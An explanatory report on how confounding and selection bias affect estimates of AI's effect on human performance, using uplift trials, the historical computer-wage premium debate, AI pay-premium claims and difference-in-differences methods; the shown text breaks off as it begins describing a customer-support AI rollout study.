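# Confounding and selection in studies of whether AI makes people more capable

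## What it means to say that AI caused a gain

Studies of whether artificial intelligence (AI) makes people more capable compare how people perform with and without an AI system. They might measure how many tasks an employee finishes in a week, how many hours a programmer needs to change software, or whether a beginner completes a laboratory task. Many of these studies report large gains. Part of such a gain may come from the AI, and part from who used it, which tasks they did and how skilled they already were. Economists and statisticians have worked on separating these causes for about a century, mostly in problems unrelated to AI, and most of their methods apply to these studies.

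The evidence comes from three kinds of study. Workplace productivity studies follow people doing their ordinary jobs, and employers and policymakers use them to decide where to introduce AI and to anticipate its effects on the workforce. Human uplift trials have people do tasks with or without AI, and their results inform the safety rules that governments and AI companies set for new models. Trials of dangerous capabilities are uplift trials whose tasks stand in for something harmful, such as a cyber-attack or the misuse of biology. Their results inform companies' decisions about whether to release a model and how tightly to restrict it.

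The law increasingly backs these decisions. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require companies to report their safety evaluations publicly. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this legal background and reports interviews with 16 researchers who run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven tried in some way to measure misuse. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

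Plain productivity figures can also matter for safety. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, runs trials with software developers partly because faster programming may speed up AI research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a doubling of the pace of its own AI progress as a warning threshold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, shows that whether Anthropic has reached this threshold depends heavily on what counts as a gain.

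### One person, two outcomes

Suppose an employee finishes 11 tasks this week with an AI assistant. The AI caused a gain of one task if the same employee would have finished 10 in the same week without it. Statisticians call these two numbers potential outcomes, and only one of them can ever be observed. The notation goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923, and Donald Rubin brought it into general use from 1974. Cunningham stresses in his textbook chapter *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* that more data cannot supply the missing outcomes, since half of them remain unobserved however many people a researcher adds.

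Researchers cannot observe the same person's week both with and without AI, so they use somebody else's week for comparison, and the estimate depends on whose week they choose. Some evaluations have no comparison at all. Before an international summit in November 2023, the UK's AI Safety Institute (2024), a government body, worked with the security firm Trail of Bits to assess how much language models (the text-producing systems behind chatbots) help a novice carry out a cyber-attack. Experts broke an attack into steps and scored the models on each. They concluded that the models might help novices with a limited number of tasks, but the Institute acknowledged that it had no baseline of people working without a model. The scores are informative about the models, but they provide no estimate of the difference between how a novice would do with a model and without one.

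To estimate how AI users would have performed without AI, studies usually compare them with people who do not use it. But whatever led those people not to use AI may also affect their work. Something that affects both whether a person uses AI and how well they perform is called a confounder.

An invented firm has 100 workers. Fifty are strong and finish 10 tasks a week without AI, and the other fifty are weak and finish 6. AI adds one task a week for anyone who uses it. The strong workers are more interested in new tools, so 40 of them use AI, compared with 10 of the weak ones.

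| | Strong workers | Weak workers | Average output | Average if nobody had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40, at 11 tasks each | 10, at 7 tasks each | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Non-users | 10, at 10 tasks each | 40, at 6 tasks each | 6.8 | 6.8 |

Users finish 3.4 more tasks than non-users, or 50% more, but AI accounts for only one of those tasks. Users would have averaged 9.2 tasks without AI, so it raised their output by about 11%. The other 2.4 tasks are selection bias, the part of a measured difference that comes from who or what ended up in the groups compared, or in the study at all. A manager who saw only the two averages might attribute the whole 50% to AI.

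The split follows from adding and subtracting the same number, the users' output without AI:

10.2 − 6.8 = (10.2 − 9.2) + (9.2 − 6.8)

In general terms, write Y₁ for a person's result with AI, Y₀ for the result without it, Y for the result that actually happens, D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users, and E for an average. Then

E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

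or, in words: users minus non-users equals the effect on users plus the difference that would exist without AI. Angrist and Pischke (2008), in *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, build their account of experiments on this identity. It requires no assumption about the people or the technology. What makes it awkward in practice is that the 9.2 appears in no firm's records.

Their example shows that the bias can be large enough to reverse the sign. In a 2005 American health survey, people rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). The 7,774 who had spent a night in hospital in the past year averaged 2.79, and the 90,049 who had not averaged 2.07. The gap probably arises because ill people go to hospital, not because hospitals make people ill. The large sample doesn't remove this bias. The difference is about 59 times its standard error, so the survey measured it very precisely, but it isn't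 the effect of hospital care.

In the invented firm, the confounding is easy to remove. Comparing strong users with strong non-users (11 tasks against 10) and weak users with weak non-users (7 against 6) gives a difference of one task each time. This works because skill is the only confounder and the firm has recorded who is strong. Real firms may record job grade or past output, but they are much less likely to record curiosity, ambition or a manager's encouragement, any of which could lead people both to use AI and to do better work.

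AI may also help some people more than others. If the users stay the same, but AI adds two tasks for each of them and would have added none for the non-users, the average effect across all 100 workers is still one task. The gap between users and non-users, however, is now 4.4 tasks. Of that gap, one task is the average effect, 2.4 are the difference in unaided output, and one more arises because the people who gain from AI are the people who use it. This is called selection on gains, in which the people or tasks that benefit most from AI are the most likely to use it, or to leave a study that takes it away.

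Cunningham illustrates this with an imaginary doctor who knows how long each of ten Covid patients would live with and without a ventilator, and ventilates only those it would help. Ventilators lengthen life by an average of 0.6 years across all ten patients, and by 4.4 years for those who get them. Yet the ventilated patients live 0.4 years less on average than the others, because they were much sicker to begin with. The comparison is misleading because the doctor correctly chose patients by whether they would benefit. Data on workers who sensibly use AI where it helps them have the same problem.

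### What chance removes

In a randomised controlled trial, or RCT, chance decides who gets AI. If 50 of the firm's 100 workers are drawn by lot to use AI, each group will on average have 25 strong and 25 weak workers. Those with AI finish an average of 9 tasks each and those without finish 8, a gap of one task. The draw also balances ambition and everything else that existed beforehand, on average, and nobody has to measure these traits or even think of them. The second term in the identity falls to zero on average because the draw doesn't depend on how people would have done unaided. It doesn't depend on how much they stand to gain either, so the effect on those with AI matches the effect on everyone.

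Angrist and Pischke use hormone replacement therapy to show how much difference this can make. A large survey of American nurses found better health among women who took the therapy, but a later randomised trial found few benefits and serious side effects.

Random assignment balances the groups only on average. A particular draw may put 28 strong workers in the AI group instead of 25, and the measured gap is then nearly 1.5 tasks. With 100 workers, chance can produce almost any gap between 0.2 and 1.8 tasks, but with 10,000 the range shrinks to roughly 0.9 to 1.1. Statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, therefore depends on the number of participants. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were small, with a median of 110 participants.

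### What chance leaves in place

A lottery settles who gets the offer of AI. It has no hold over what people do next, or over who entered the draw.

Some people who are offered AI don't use it. If 25 of the 50 workers given AI never open it, their group's average rises by half a task instead of one. That half task is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being offered AI. Researchers calculate it by comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of who used the tool. It may be the right number for an employer deciding whether to buy licences. To measure the effect of using AI, researchers instead estimate the complier effect, which is the average effect on people who use AI only because the trial offered it.

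Some people refuse to take part in a trial if they might have to work without AI. In a METR trial that began in August 2025, a growing share of developers would not agree to do half of their work without it. Suppose AI helps half of a workforce complete two more tasks each and doesn't help the other half. If half of the people who benefit stay out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial of the rest will show an average gain of 0.67 tasks, instead of the workforce's average of 1.

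Attrition, the loss of participants or tasks after assignment, biases a result when it differs between groups. If ten weak workers in the group without AI give up, the more skilled 40 who remain average 8.5 tasks, and the measured effect of AI drops from 1 to 0.5. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) mistakenly describes this kind of dropout as inflating the apparent effect.

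Contamination, the use of AI by people assigned to work without it, also shrinks the measured gap when AI helps. If ten of the 50 control workers use a chatbot, the gap falls to 0.8. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group probably could not get the drug if they tried. Control workers can easily open a chatbot in a browser. The incentives that researchers offer to make people try as hard as they would in real life also increase the temptation to use one.

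The choice of tasks can also distort the measured gain. When participants bring their own work to a trial, as METR's developers did, they can withhold the tasks they would hate to do without AI, which are probably the ones where it helps most. Randomization can't correct for this because it balances only the tasks that participants submit. Outside trials, people with AI shift towards work that it has made easier, which is called task substitution.

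Finally, a sound result may not apply to other people. One interviewee wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because lawyers' time costs too much. Researchers who study misuse cannot recruit the people they worry about, so they use students or professionals whose motives differ. A result may also stop applying to the same participants as they gain experience. Another interviewee expected complete novices at using AI to show little benefit, but thought six months of practice might change that.

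Drug trials can also keep participants from knowing whether they received the treatment, but in most of these trials participants know whether they have AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists two opposite reactions in the control group: discouragement, which exaggerates the effect of AI, and extra effort to prove a point, which hides it. Nobody can say in advance which reaction will be stronger.

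### Three kinds of validity

Methodologists sort these problems by the claim each one weakens. Internal validity is the extent to which AI caused the difference a study found among its participants. External validity is the extent to which that effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. Construct validity is the extent to which what a study compared and scored matches the idea it is supposed to be about.

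The type of validity harmed often depends on when people drop out. A developer who refuses to take part before random assignment leaves the two groups comparable, so the refusal harms only external validity. One who quits after learning their assignment harms internal validity as well. Designs that protect one type of validity can also weaken the other. A short test in a supervised room keeps chatbots away from the control group but resembles few people's jobs, whereas months of observation in a real office give colleagues many chances to pass the AI's answers on to the control group.

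Construct validity gets less attention, perhaps because randomisation does so little to ensure it. A trial might show beyond doubt that AI makes people write longer reports, and still be no evidence that they write better ones. Construct validity also depends on the comparison condition, since "without AI" can mean several things. Some trials give the control group ordinary internet search, some allow other software, and some provide a human expert. The AI Safety Institute found that search and language models often gave people broadly the same level of information, though models were sometimes faster and in some cases could coach a user through a difficulty. Models were also wrong often enough that they might leave a novice worse off. Trials of the same model could therefore produce very different but correct estimates, depending on whether the control group had a search engine or only pen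 and paper.

### The meanings of "uplift"

Much of this literature describes its results as "uplift", a word with no settled meaning. For the AI Safety Institute, a human uplift evaluation assesses how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects other uses. The research organisation RAND applies the word to any increase in human performance from access to AI. Anthropic ties it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons without defining how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it has meant improvement from one version of a model to the next, which doesn't involve human performance. In marketing, "uplift modelling" is a technique for predicting which customers will respond to an offer.

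The word "uplift" also implies improvement. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find none. In METR's trial of early 2025, for example, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer over their tasks when they were allowed AI. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the neutral "treatment effect" for this reason. But "uplift" is too well established in AI policy to avoid, so from here on this report uses it to mean the change in a person's performance caused by access to AI, compared with the same person's performance without it. Uplift in this sense can be negative, and it applies to both harmless and harmful tasks.

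Whether AI appears to help weak workers more than strong ones can also depend on the unit used to measure the gain. In the invented firm, AI adds one task for everybody, which is a 10% gain for a strong worker and a 17% gain for a weak one. The weak worker therefore benefits more in percentage terms, although both gain the same number of tasks. In a May note on definitions, METR (2026) expresses uplift as a factor and distinguishes three versions of it, based on the tasks people did before AI, the tasks they do now, or the value of what they produce.

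The size of a gain also depends on whose performance, or what output, is being measured. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that this would make a researcher about 2.8 times as productive, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that the new code is as good as the old. Research also needs computing power, which AI assistants do not supply. After accounting for this, he estimates that the company's overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the doubling that Anthropic treats as its threshold.

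## The dispute over whether computers raised wages

Economists met the same problem when they studied whether computers raised wages. Between 1979 and 1989, the earnings advantage of American college graduates over high-school graduates grew from 38% to 55%, and many economists suspected that computers had made skilled workers more valuable. Their evidence was mostly indirect, from whole industries or from trends over time. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger, 1991) looked instead at the people who used computers. If a computer makes employees more productive, employers should be willing to pay them more than similar people who work without one. Krueger published the paper in a journal in 1993, and other researchers cited it widely.

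### Krueger's regression

His main source was the Current Population Survey, a large US government survey of households, in which interviewers asked about computers in October 1984 and October 1989. In those five years the share of workers who used a computer on the job rose from 24.6% to 37.4%. For about 13,300 workers in each year Krueger also knew the hourly wage, and he fitted this equation:

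ln W = Xβ + αC + ε

W is the wage, X is a list of characteristics such as education, experience and sex, C is 1 for people who use a computer at work and 0 for everyone else, and ε is everything else that affects pay. α is the gap in log pay between users and non-users with the same X. It equals the effect of computers only if X includes every confounder.

In 1989 computer users earned 38% more than non-users. The gap shrank to 21% when Krueger compared people with the same education, experience, sex, union membership and other characteristics. It fell to 14% when he also compared people within 44 broad occupations, and to 11% when he added 48 industries. He settled on a premium of 10 to 15%. Comparing within occupations may understate the premium, because computer skills could help someone get into a better-paid occupation. But the gap kept shrinking as Krueger added characteristics, and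 he acknowledged that it might shrink further with ones the survey missed.

The premium was also suspiciously large. Handel's *Computers and the Wage Structure* pointed out that it was more than twice the return to an extra year of education. If the premium were purely a return to skill, learning to use an office computer would have to raise wages as much as about two years of school.

Krueger tested in several ways whether the premium came from the computer or the person. If computer users earn more because they are more able, people who use a computer only at home should earn a similar premium. In 1989 they earned 7% more than people who used no computer, while people who used one only at work earned 18% more. Krueger also used High School and Beyond, a survey of young people that included their test scores, grades and parents' education. Among those who had left education after high school,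 controlling for these characteristics left the premium almost unchanged at about 11%. Among secretaries, who do fairly similar work, those who used a computer earned 9% more in 1989. Krueger also telephoned temporary employment agencies, and 98% of those that answered said employers would pay more for a secretary with computer skills.

He also found that the premium was 20% among non-union workers and 8% among union members. Unions help workers claim a share of profits, so he would have expected a larger premium among union members if prosperous firms had bought more computers and paid everyone better. The premium rose slightly between 1984 and 1989, although it should have fallen if the ablest workers had got computers first and less able ones had followed. Across 485 occupations, pay grew faster where computer use grew faster, by about 1% for each extra ten percentage points of workers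 using computers.

Krueger tentatively concluded that computers caused the premium. He estimated that their spread could account for a third to a half of the rise in the return to education from 1984 to 1989.

### Pencils, telephones and chairs

DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, repeated the regression with German data. Their paper, which appeared in a journal in 1997, used three surveys of West German employees with just under 30,000 people in each. German computer users earned 11 to 17% more after similar controls, close to the American figures. But the German interviewers had also asked about other tools, and DiNardo and Pischke put each of these into the equation in place of the computer. The table gives the pay gaps they found, in percent. (These are coefficients multiplied by 100, which slightly understate the larger gaps: 17.1 means nearly 19%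 higher pay.)

| Used at work | 1979 | 1985–86 | 1991–92 | 1979, within occupations | 1985–86, within occupations | 1991–92, within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 11.2 | 15.7 | 17.1 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 8.3 |
| Pen or pencil | 12.2 | 11.2 | 12.7 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Telephone | 13.1 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Calculator | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Chair (mostly sits) | 10.5 | 10.2 | – | 4.2 | 3.6 | – |
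| Hand tools | −11.7 | −8.7 | −9.2 | – | – | – |

Almost anyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill, and using a hammer doesn't lower anyone's wages by a tenth. People who used pencils, telephones and chairs tended to work in offices, where pay was higher, while people who used hammers tended to work elsewhere.

The pencil regression is a placebo test, which repeats the same analysis on something that cannot have the claimed effect, to see whether an "effect" appears anyway. Suppose the fifty AI users in the invented firm of 100 workers had pencils instead of AI, and the pencils did nothing. They would finish 9.2 tasks a week and their colleagues 6.8, a 35% gap due entirely to selection bias.

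A placebo test measures the selection bias for the placebo. The bias for the real tool is the same only if the same kinds of people end up using both. The 4.4 left after subtracting the pencil's 12.7 from the computer's 17.1 therefore can't be taken as the effect of computers, because computers may have gone to people who were already better paid than pencil users, or to people who were paid less. The test does show that this method, applied to these workers, can produce a premium of more than 10% for a tool that has no effect. DiNardo and Pischke imagined a research assistant who uses the pencil variable by mistake, and doubted that the economist in charge would notice from the wage regressions.

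The right-hand columns of the table show the premiums that remained when they compared people within the same detailed occupation (501 occupations in 1979 and 1,073 in 1991–92). The comparison removed roughly half of most premiums, and more than three quarters of the computer premium in 1979. Pencil users still earned about 5% more than others in the same occupation. Pencils presumably don't raise wages, so even a thousand occupational categories had failed to remove the selection bias. It would be optimistic to assume that the categories had removed it for computers.

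### Computer skills that people did not use

In the 1979 survey, interviewers also asked whether people knew how to use a computer. About 16% did, and nearly two thirds of them did not use one at work. In a competitive labour market, a scarce skill should raise pay wherever its owner works, because an employer who doesn't pay for it risks losing the worker to one who does. DiNardo and Pischke therefore expected computer knowledge to matter more than computer use. When they included both in the wage equation, the premium was 12% for knowledge and 4% for use. Within occupations, the premium for knowledge was 6% and the premium for use fell to zero.

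About a tenth of the workforce had computer skills they did not use at work, yet still earned extra. Employers would pay that only if these people were worth it in their other duties, so they must have had some other quality, perhaps the enterprise that led them to learn about computers in the 1970s. The same quality could explain the higher pay of people who did use computers, so the extra pay does not establish that computer skills raised wages.

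Evidence from other countries was less favorable to this argument. In the High School and Beyond data, DiNardo and Pischke themselves found a 13% wage premium for computer use and a slightly negative one for computer knowledge. Bell (1996), in *Skill-Biased Technical Change and Wages*, studied Britons born in the same week of March 1958 and also found no reward for computer skills once he controlled for computer use at work. He concluded that the premium reflected productivity. Handel's American data are evidence against that conclusion. In 1991, 21% of the workers who answered the question said their computer skills were not good enough for their job, yet Handel did not find that they earned less than other computer users. However, about a fifth of the answers were missing.

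### Krueger's checks reconsidered

DiNardo and Pischke had an alternative explanation for the result of each of Krueger's checks. Unions narrow all pay differences, so they would shrink a premium for ability as much as one for computer skills. The premium's slight rise between 1984 and 1989 could reflect the growing reward for all skills in the United States. Computers also did not necessarily spread from abler workers to less able ones, since specialists used the early mainframes and personal computers may then have spread to better-paid managers. Krueger found the highest premium among people who used email, and he attributed this to executives. The premium for computer-aided design was smaller, although it probably does more for output.

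Owning a home computer may be a weaker sign of ability than using one at work, or it may be a sign of having money. Young Americans with a video recorder at home earned about 4% more than those without, and few people would attribute the difference to the recorder.

Test scores were a poor control in Krueger's sample. Young workers with higher scores earned slightly less, so employers were not paying them for whatever the tests measured. In Germany, adding school grades and the father's occupation as controls hardly changed the pencil premium, which also suggests that such controls miss the traits that matter for wages.

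Of the checks, the comparison of occupations changed most on re-examination. When DiNardo and Pischke controlled for the average education of each occupation's workers in 1984, the coefficient on growth in computer use fell from 0.095 to −0.048, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Pay had risen fastest in occupations with highly educated workers. But the result depended on the choice of control, and using the occupation's 1984 wage instead of education raised the coefficient to 0.113.

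DiNardo and Pischke's placebo test also gave weaker evidence of selection in America. In the High School and Beyond survey, people who had used a calculator at work earned only about 2% more, compared with 11% for computers. If selection explained most of the computer premium, the calculator premium should have been substantial, because calculator use also marks people out as office workers and could plausibly make them more productive. DiNardo and Pischke suggested that the countries might differ, or that Americans two to four years out of high school were too young to compare with the whole German workforce.

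The German computer premium also held up better than the others when they included all the tools in the same regression. Within occupations in 1991–92, it was 6.9%, while the pencil premium fell to 0.7%, too small to distinguish from zero. This could be because computers raised wages, or just because computer use was the best available marker of the kind of person who is well paid.

### Following the same workers

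A more direct approach is to follow people over time and see whether their pay rises when they start using a computer. This comparison removes the effect of any trait that stays the same and that employers reward equally throughout.

Bell had wages for the same people in 1981, when they were 23, and in 1991, when they were 33. Comparing different people in 1991, he found a premium for computer use of 35% with basic controls and 15% after controlling for 53 occupations. Controlling for test scores from age 16 barely reduced the premium, even though people with higher scores earned more in his data, unlike in Krueger's. When he compared each person's pay in the two years, about two thirds of the premium remained, according to DiNardo and Pischke. This did not persuade them, because Bell did not know who had used a computer in 1981 and assumed that nobody had. Skilled people's pay also tends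 to grow faster between 23 and 33 with or without a computer, and he could not adjust for this because everyone in his sample was the same age.

The French results were very different. An early version of a study that followed French workers found a premium of 7% when comparing different people and less than 1% when comparing the same people over time. A later version, *New Technologies, Wages and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1997), put the gap between users and non-users at 15 to 20% and the total return to computer use at 2%, or at most 4% after allowing for measurement errors. The users had already earned more before they got computers. The return may build up slowly. *Does Unmeasured Ability Explain the Higher Wages of New Technology Workers* (Entorf and Kramarz, 1997) estimated that each year of experience with the technology added around 1% to pay.

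The discrepancy may arise partly because pay differences widened in Britain during the 1980s but not in France. Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, explains that if employers start to pay more for ability, following the same workers no longer removes the influence of ability, and the resulting rise in pay is wrongly attributed to computers. This would make the British estimate too high. She also describes an opposite bias: employers seldom cut wages, so people who stop using a computer may keep whatever they gained from it, which makes the effect look smaller.

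*The Returns to Computer Use Revisited, Again* used matched records of Canadian workers and their employers to correct for differences among both workers and workplaces, and found a wage premium for computer use of almost 4%. Leaving out either correction more than doubles the estimate. *Technological Change and Wages* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1997) similarly found that American industries with rapid technological change paid more mainly because better workers had moved into them.

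Spitz-Oener also repeated the pencil test on the German survey of 1998–99. After she controlled for personal characteristics and the tasks people did, computer users earned 12% more, while pencil users earned no detectable premium. Within occupations, the computer premium was still about 8%. To explain the premium, she speculated that computers took over routine tasks and left their users doing more analysis and dealing more with people, both of which pay better. She also estimated that computer users gained more from computers than non-users would have, which is called selection on gains.

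The missing pencil premium is weaker evidence for a computer effect than it looks. By 1998–99, 92% of the workers used a pencil, and typical users included mechanics, electricians and nurses. Pencil use no longer distinguished office workers from everyone else, so it was no longer a good placebo for computer use. Sitting down to work was still a good placebo, and people who did so still earned a premium when Spitz-Oener entered all the tools together.

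### A lottery for computers

Fairlie and Bahr, in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings*, gave out computers at random. In autumn 2006, 286 new students on financial aid at Butte College, a community college in northern California, entered a draw, and 141 won a refurbished computer to use at home. By the end of their second year, two thirds of the winners rated their computer skills as very good or excellent, compared with half of the others. Fairlie and Bahr then followed everyone's earnings in state records for seven years. The winners earned an average of $2,640 a quarter and the others $2,808, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

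They also estimated the effect in the usual way, from a 2011 national survey. After adjusting for a long list of controls, they found that people who owned a home computer earned $1,208 more per quarter than people who didn't. Among young adults with some college education, the group most like the students, the gap was $748. Matching owners to similar non-owners, a common remedy for selection, made the gap larger.

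The experiment was too small to settle the original dispute. After adjustment for the students' backgrounds, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $937 a quarter to a gain of $429. The upper end is 15% of what the control group earned, so a premium as large as Krueger's remains possible. Of the control students who answered a follow-up survey, 28% had obtained a new computer by 2008, which would shrink any difference between the groups, and a computer at home may not have the same effect as one at work. The lottery is stronger evidence against the survey method, because the $748 gap lies above the whole interval, although that figure is itself uncertain by several hundred dollars.

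Because pencil users also earned the premium, it is not evidence that computers made people more productive. But the pencil result doesn't show that computers had no effect, and DiNardo and Pischke did not claim that it did. Estimating the effect takes a better comparison, such as the French or Canadian one, which put the premium at 2 to 4% rather than 10 to 15%.

Even an accurate wage premium may be a poor measure of what computers do for people. If anyone can learn to use a new tool, competition for jobs will stop its users from keeping much of the gain, however productive it makes them. DiNardo and Pischke gave the assembly line as an example. Computers could also have increased demand for educated workers, including those who didn't use them. David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Krueger estimated that computers may explain 30 to 50% of the extra growth in demand for more-skilled workers since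 1970, according to NBER's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, and the findings about pencils don't affect that estimate.

### Pay premiums for AI

Many of the pay premiums now quoted for AI come from job adverts. *AI fluent workers earn more*, a blog post from the vendor FindSkill, cites a University of Oxford study of 10 million UK vacancies in which AI skills carried a 23% premium. It also cites a study by the data firm Lightcast in which non-technical jobs that asked for AI skills offered 28% more. AETHER's *The other half of the story* (2026) cites the consultancy PwC for a 56% premium, up from about 25% a year earlier.

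These figures are open to the same objections as Krueger's, with fewer safeguards. They compare vacancies, so they cannot show whether a worker's pay rises after learning to use AI. Handel's test of plausibility also casts doubt on the AI premium, since the same UK adverts offered only 13% more for a master's degree. AI skills may well be valuable, but adverts that mention them probably also differ in employer, seniority and type of work. A premium that doubles in a year could reflect a change in which jobs mention AI.

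Researchers could easily run a placebo test by estimating the wage premium attached to a phrase such as "stakeholder management", which reflects a job's seniority more than any scarce skill. The reports that cite these premiums don't include such a comparison. It would be useful because AI use, like computer use in the 1980s, is more common among senior staff. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) found that just over 40% of senior leaders in a large US panel used AI frequently in early 2026, about twice the share among employees who managed nobody.

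Evidence from employers is mixed. CBS News' *AI skills are in demand, but don't always command a pay premium* reports that more than 60% of the companies in a Payscale survey had changed their job listings to look for AI skills, but many were not paying extra for them. The FindSkill post also describes a hiring experiment from January 2026, in which AI skills raised the rate of interview invitations by 8 to 15 percentage points for graphic designers, office assistants and software engineers. The experiment is better evidence that employers want AI skills than any comparison of salaries, but it does not measure pay or whether the people invited would do better work.

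Some researchers find that AI lowers pay, but they compare firms instead of users. In *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025) estimate that after ChatGPT arrived, average pay in US firms whose mix of occupations was more exposed to automation fell by 4.5% relative to less exposed firms. This could happen even if the people who use AI earn more than their colleagues.

In the closest successor to the French study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official pay records and compared changes in earnings over time. They ruled out effects larger than 2% on earnings or recorded hours two years after the launch of ChatGPT. They used no placebo tool, but they needed one less than Krueger did because comparing changes removes fixed differences in pay between workers. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market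 Effects*, another version of the study, found the same results for early adopters, for intensive users and in occupations with flexible pay, where slow-moving wages are less likely to hide a gain.

The Danish estimates also showed no effect on pay for workers who reported large benefits from AI. These workers may have overestimated how much AI helped them, or the gains may have gone to their employers or into new tasks. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using pay records.

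## Which workers and firms adopt AI first

Danish workers who went on to use chatbots already earned more than similar workers before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared people of the same age, sex, experience and occupation. Users whose employers later encouraged chatbots had earned about 9% more than people who neither used chatbots nor were encouraged to, and other users had earned about 4% more. Chatbots cannot have caused these gaps, but a researcher who surveyed the workers only once, in 2024, might well have credited AI with the whole difference.

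People who take up a new tool early may be more skilled or ambitious, have managers who give scarce licences to staff they trust, or do work that suits the tool. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 large firms that already kept their code on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for software teams, when GitHub began selling its AI coding assistant, Copilot, to businesses in January 2023. The firms that later bought Copilot were already larger and hiring faster, and had more software engineers and fewer junior staff. In Denmark, employers that encouraged staff to use chatbots were slightly younger and more productive than other firms.

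As in the pencil study, much of this selection remains after controlling for occupation or education. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer-support agents who all did much the same job, but the agents who later got an AI assistant were already resolving 2.0 customer problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Information about employers doesn't help much either, since the firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard could observe explain only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. Encouragement may be largely accidental, which would make comparisons easier, or it may depend on things that no register contains, such as an enthusiastic boss.

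People may also adopt AI at unusual times. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that programmers tend to take up new tools during busy spells. In the first week after programmers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid service that had no AI features, their commits (saved bundles of changes to code) jumped by 137% compared with similar programmers. Most of the jump disappeared within about five weeks. Controlling for skill or education cannot account for such changes in a person's workload from week to week.

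### Comparing changes instead of levels

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among those who got AI with the change among those who had not yet got it. In the invented firm of 100 workers, the 50 who chose AI would have averaged 9.2 tasks a week without it, and the other 50 averaged 6.8. Suppose the firm also simplifies its paperwork when the AI arrives, so that everyone completes an extra half a task a week.

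| Tasks per week | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9.2 | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Non-users | 6.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Difference | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Comparing the groups after AI arrives gives 3.4 tasks, and comparing users with their own past gives 1.5. Subtracting one change from the other gives the correct answer, one task:

(10.7 − 9.2) − (7.3 − 6.8) = 1.0

In the notation used earlier, with ΔY₀ for the change in a person's output that would have happened without AI, the estimate equals

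E[Y₁ − Y₀ | D=1] + (E[ΔY₀ | D=1] − E[ΔY₀ | D=0])

where the first term refers to the period after AI arrives. The estimate is right if the bracket is zero, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Economists call this the parallel-trends assumption. It allows users to be better workers than non-users, but not to be improving faster. It also depends on the unit. The paperwork reform adds half a task for each group, but that is a 5% improvement for users and 7% for non-users, so trends that are parallel in tasks are not parallel in percentages.

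Researchers cannot test this assumption directly, so they check whether the two groups' output followed similar trends before adoption. If users' output relative to non-users' had already risen by 0.3 tasks over the previous period, about 0.3 of a later gain would probably have happened anyway. An event study extends this check by plotting the gap between the groups for each month before and after adoption. A flat line followed by a jump is reassuring. However, a small study can easily miss a slope, and even a flat line before adoption cannot rule out that the jump came from a new manager or a busy spell that began in the same month.

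Another problem arises when people get AI at different times. The usual regression gives every person and every month its own constant and estimates a single effect, β:

Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + δₜ + β·AIᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here AIᵢₜ is 1 from the month person i gets AI onward. Suppose two teams would each finish 8 tasks a quarter without AI, and AI adds one task in a team's first quarter of use and three in its second.

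| Tasks per week | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early team (AI from quarter 2) | 8 | 9 | 11 |
| Late team (AI from quarter 3) | 8 | 8 | 9 |

From the first quarter to the second, the early team gains one task and the late team gains none, so the estimated effect is one, which is correct. From the second quarter to the third, the late team gains one task, but the early team gains two as it gets better at using AI. With the early team as the control group, AI appears to reduce the late team's output by one task. The regression gives these two comparisons equal weight here and reports an effect of zero, although AI helped both teams. Newer methods avoid this by using only people who don't have AI yet as the control group.

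### A rollout limited by two trainers

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had records for 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions by text chat for an American business-software company. An AI assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore.

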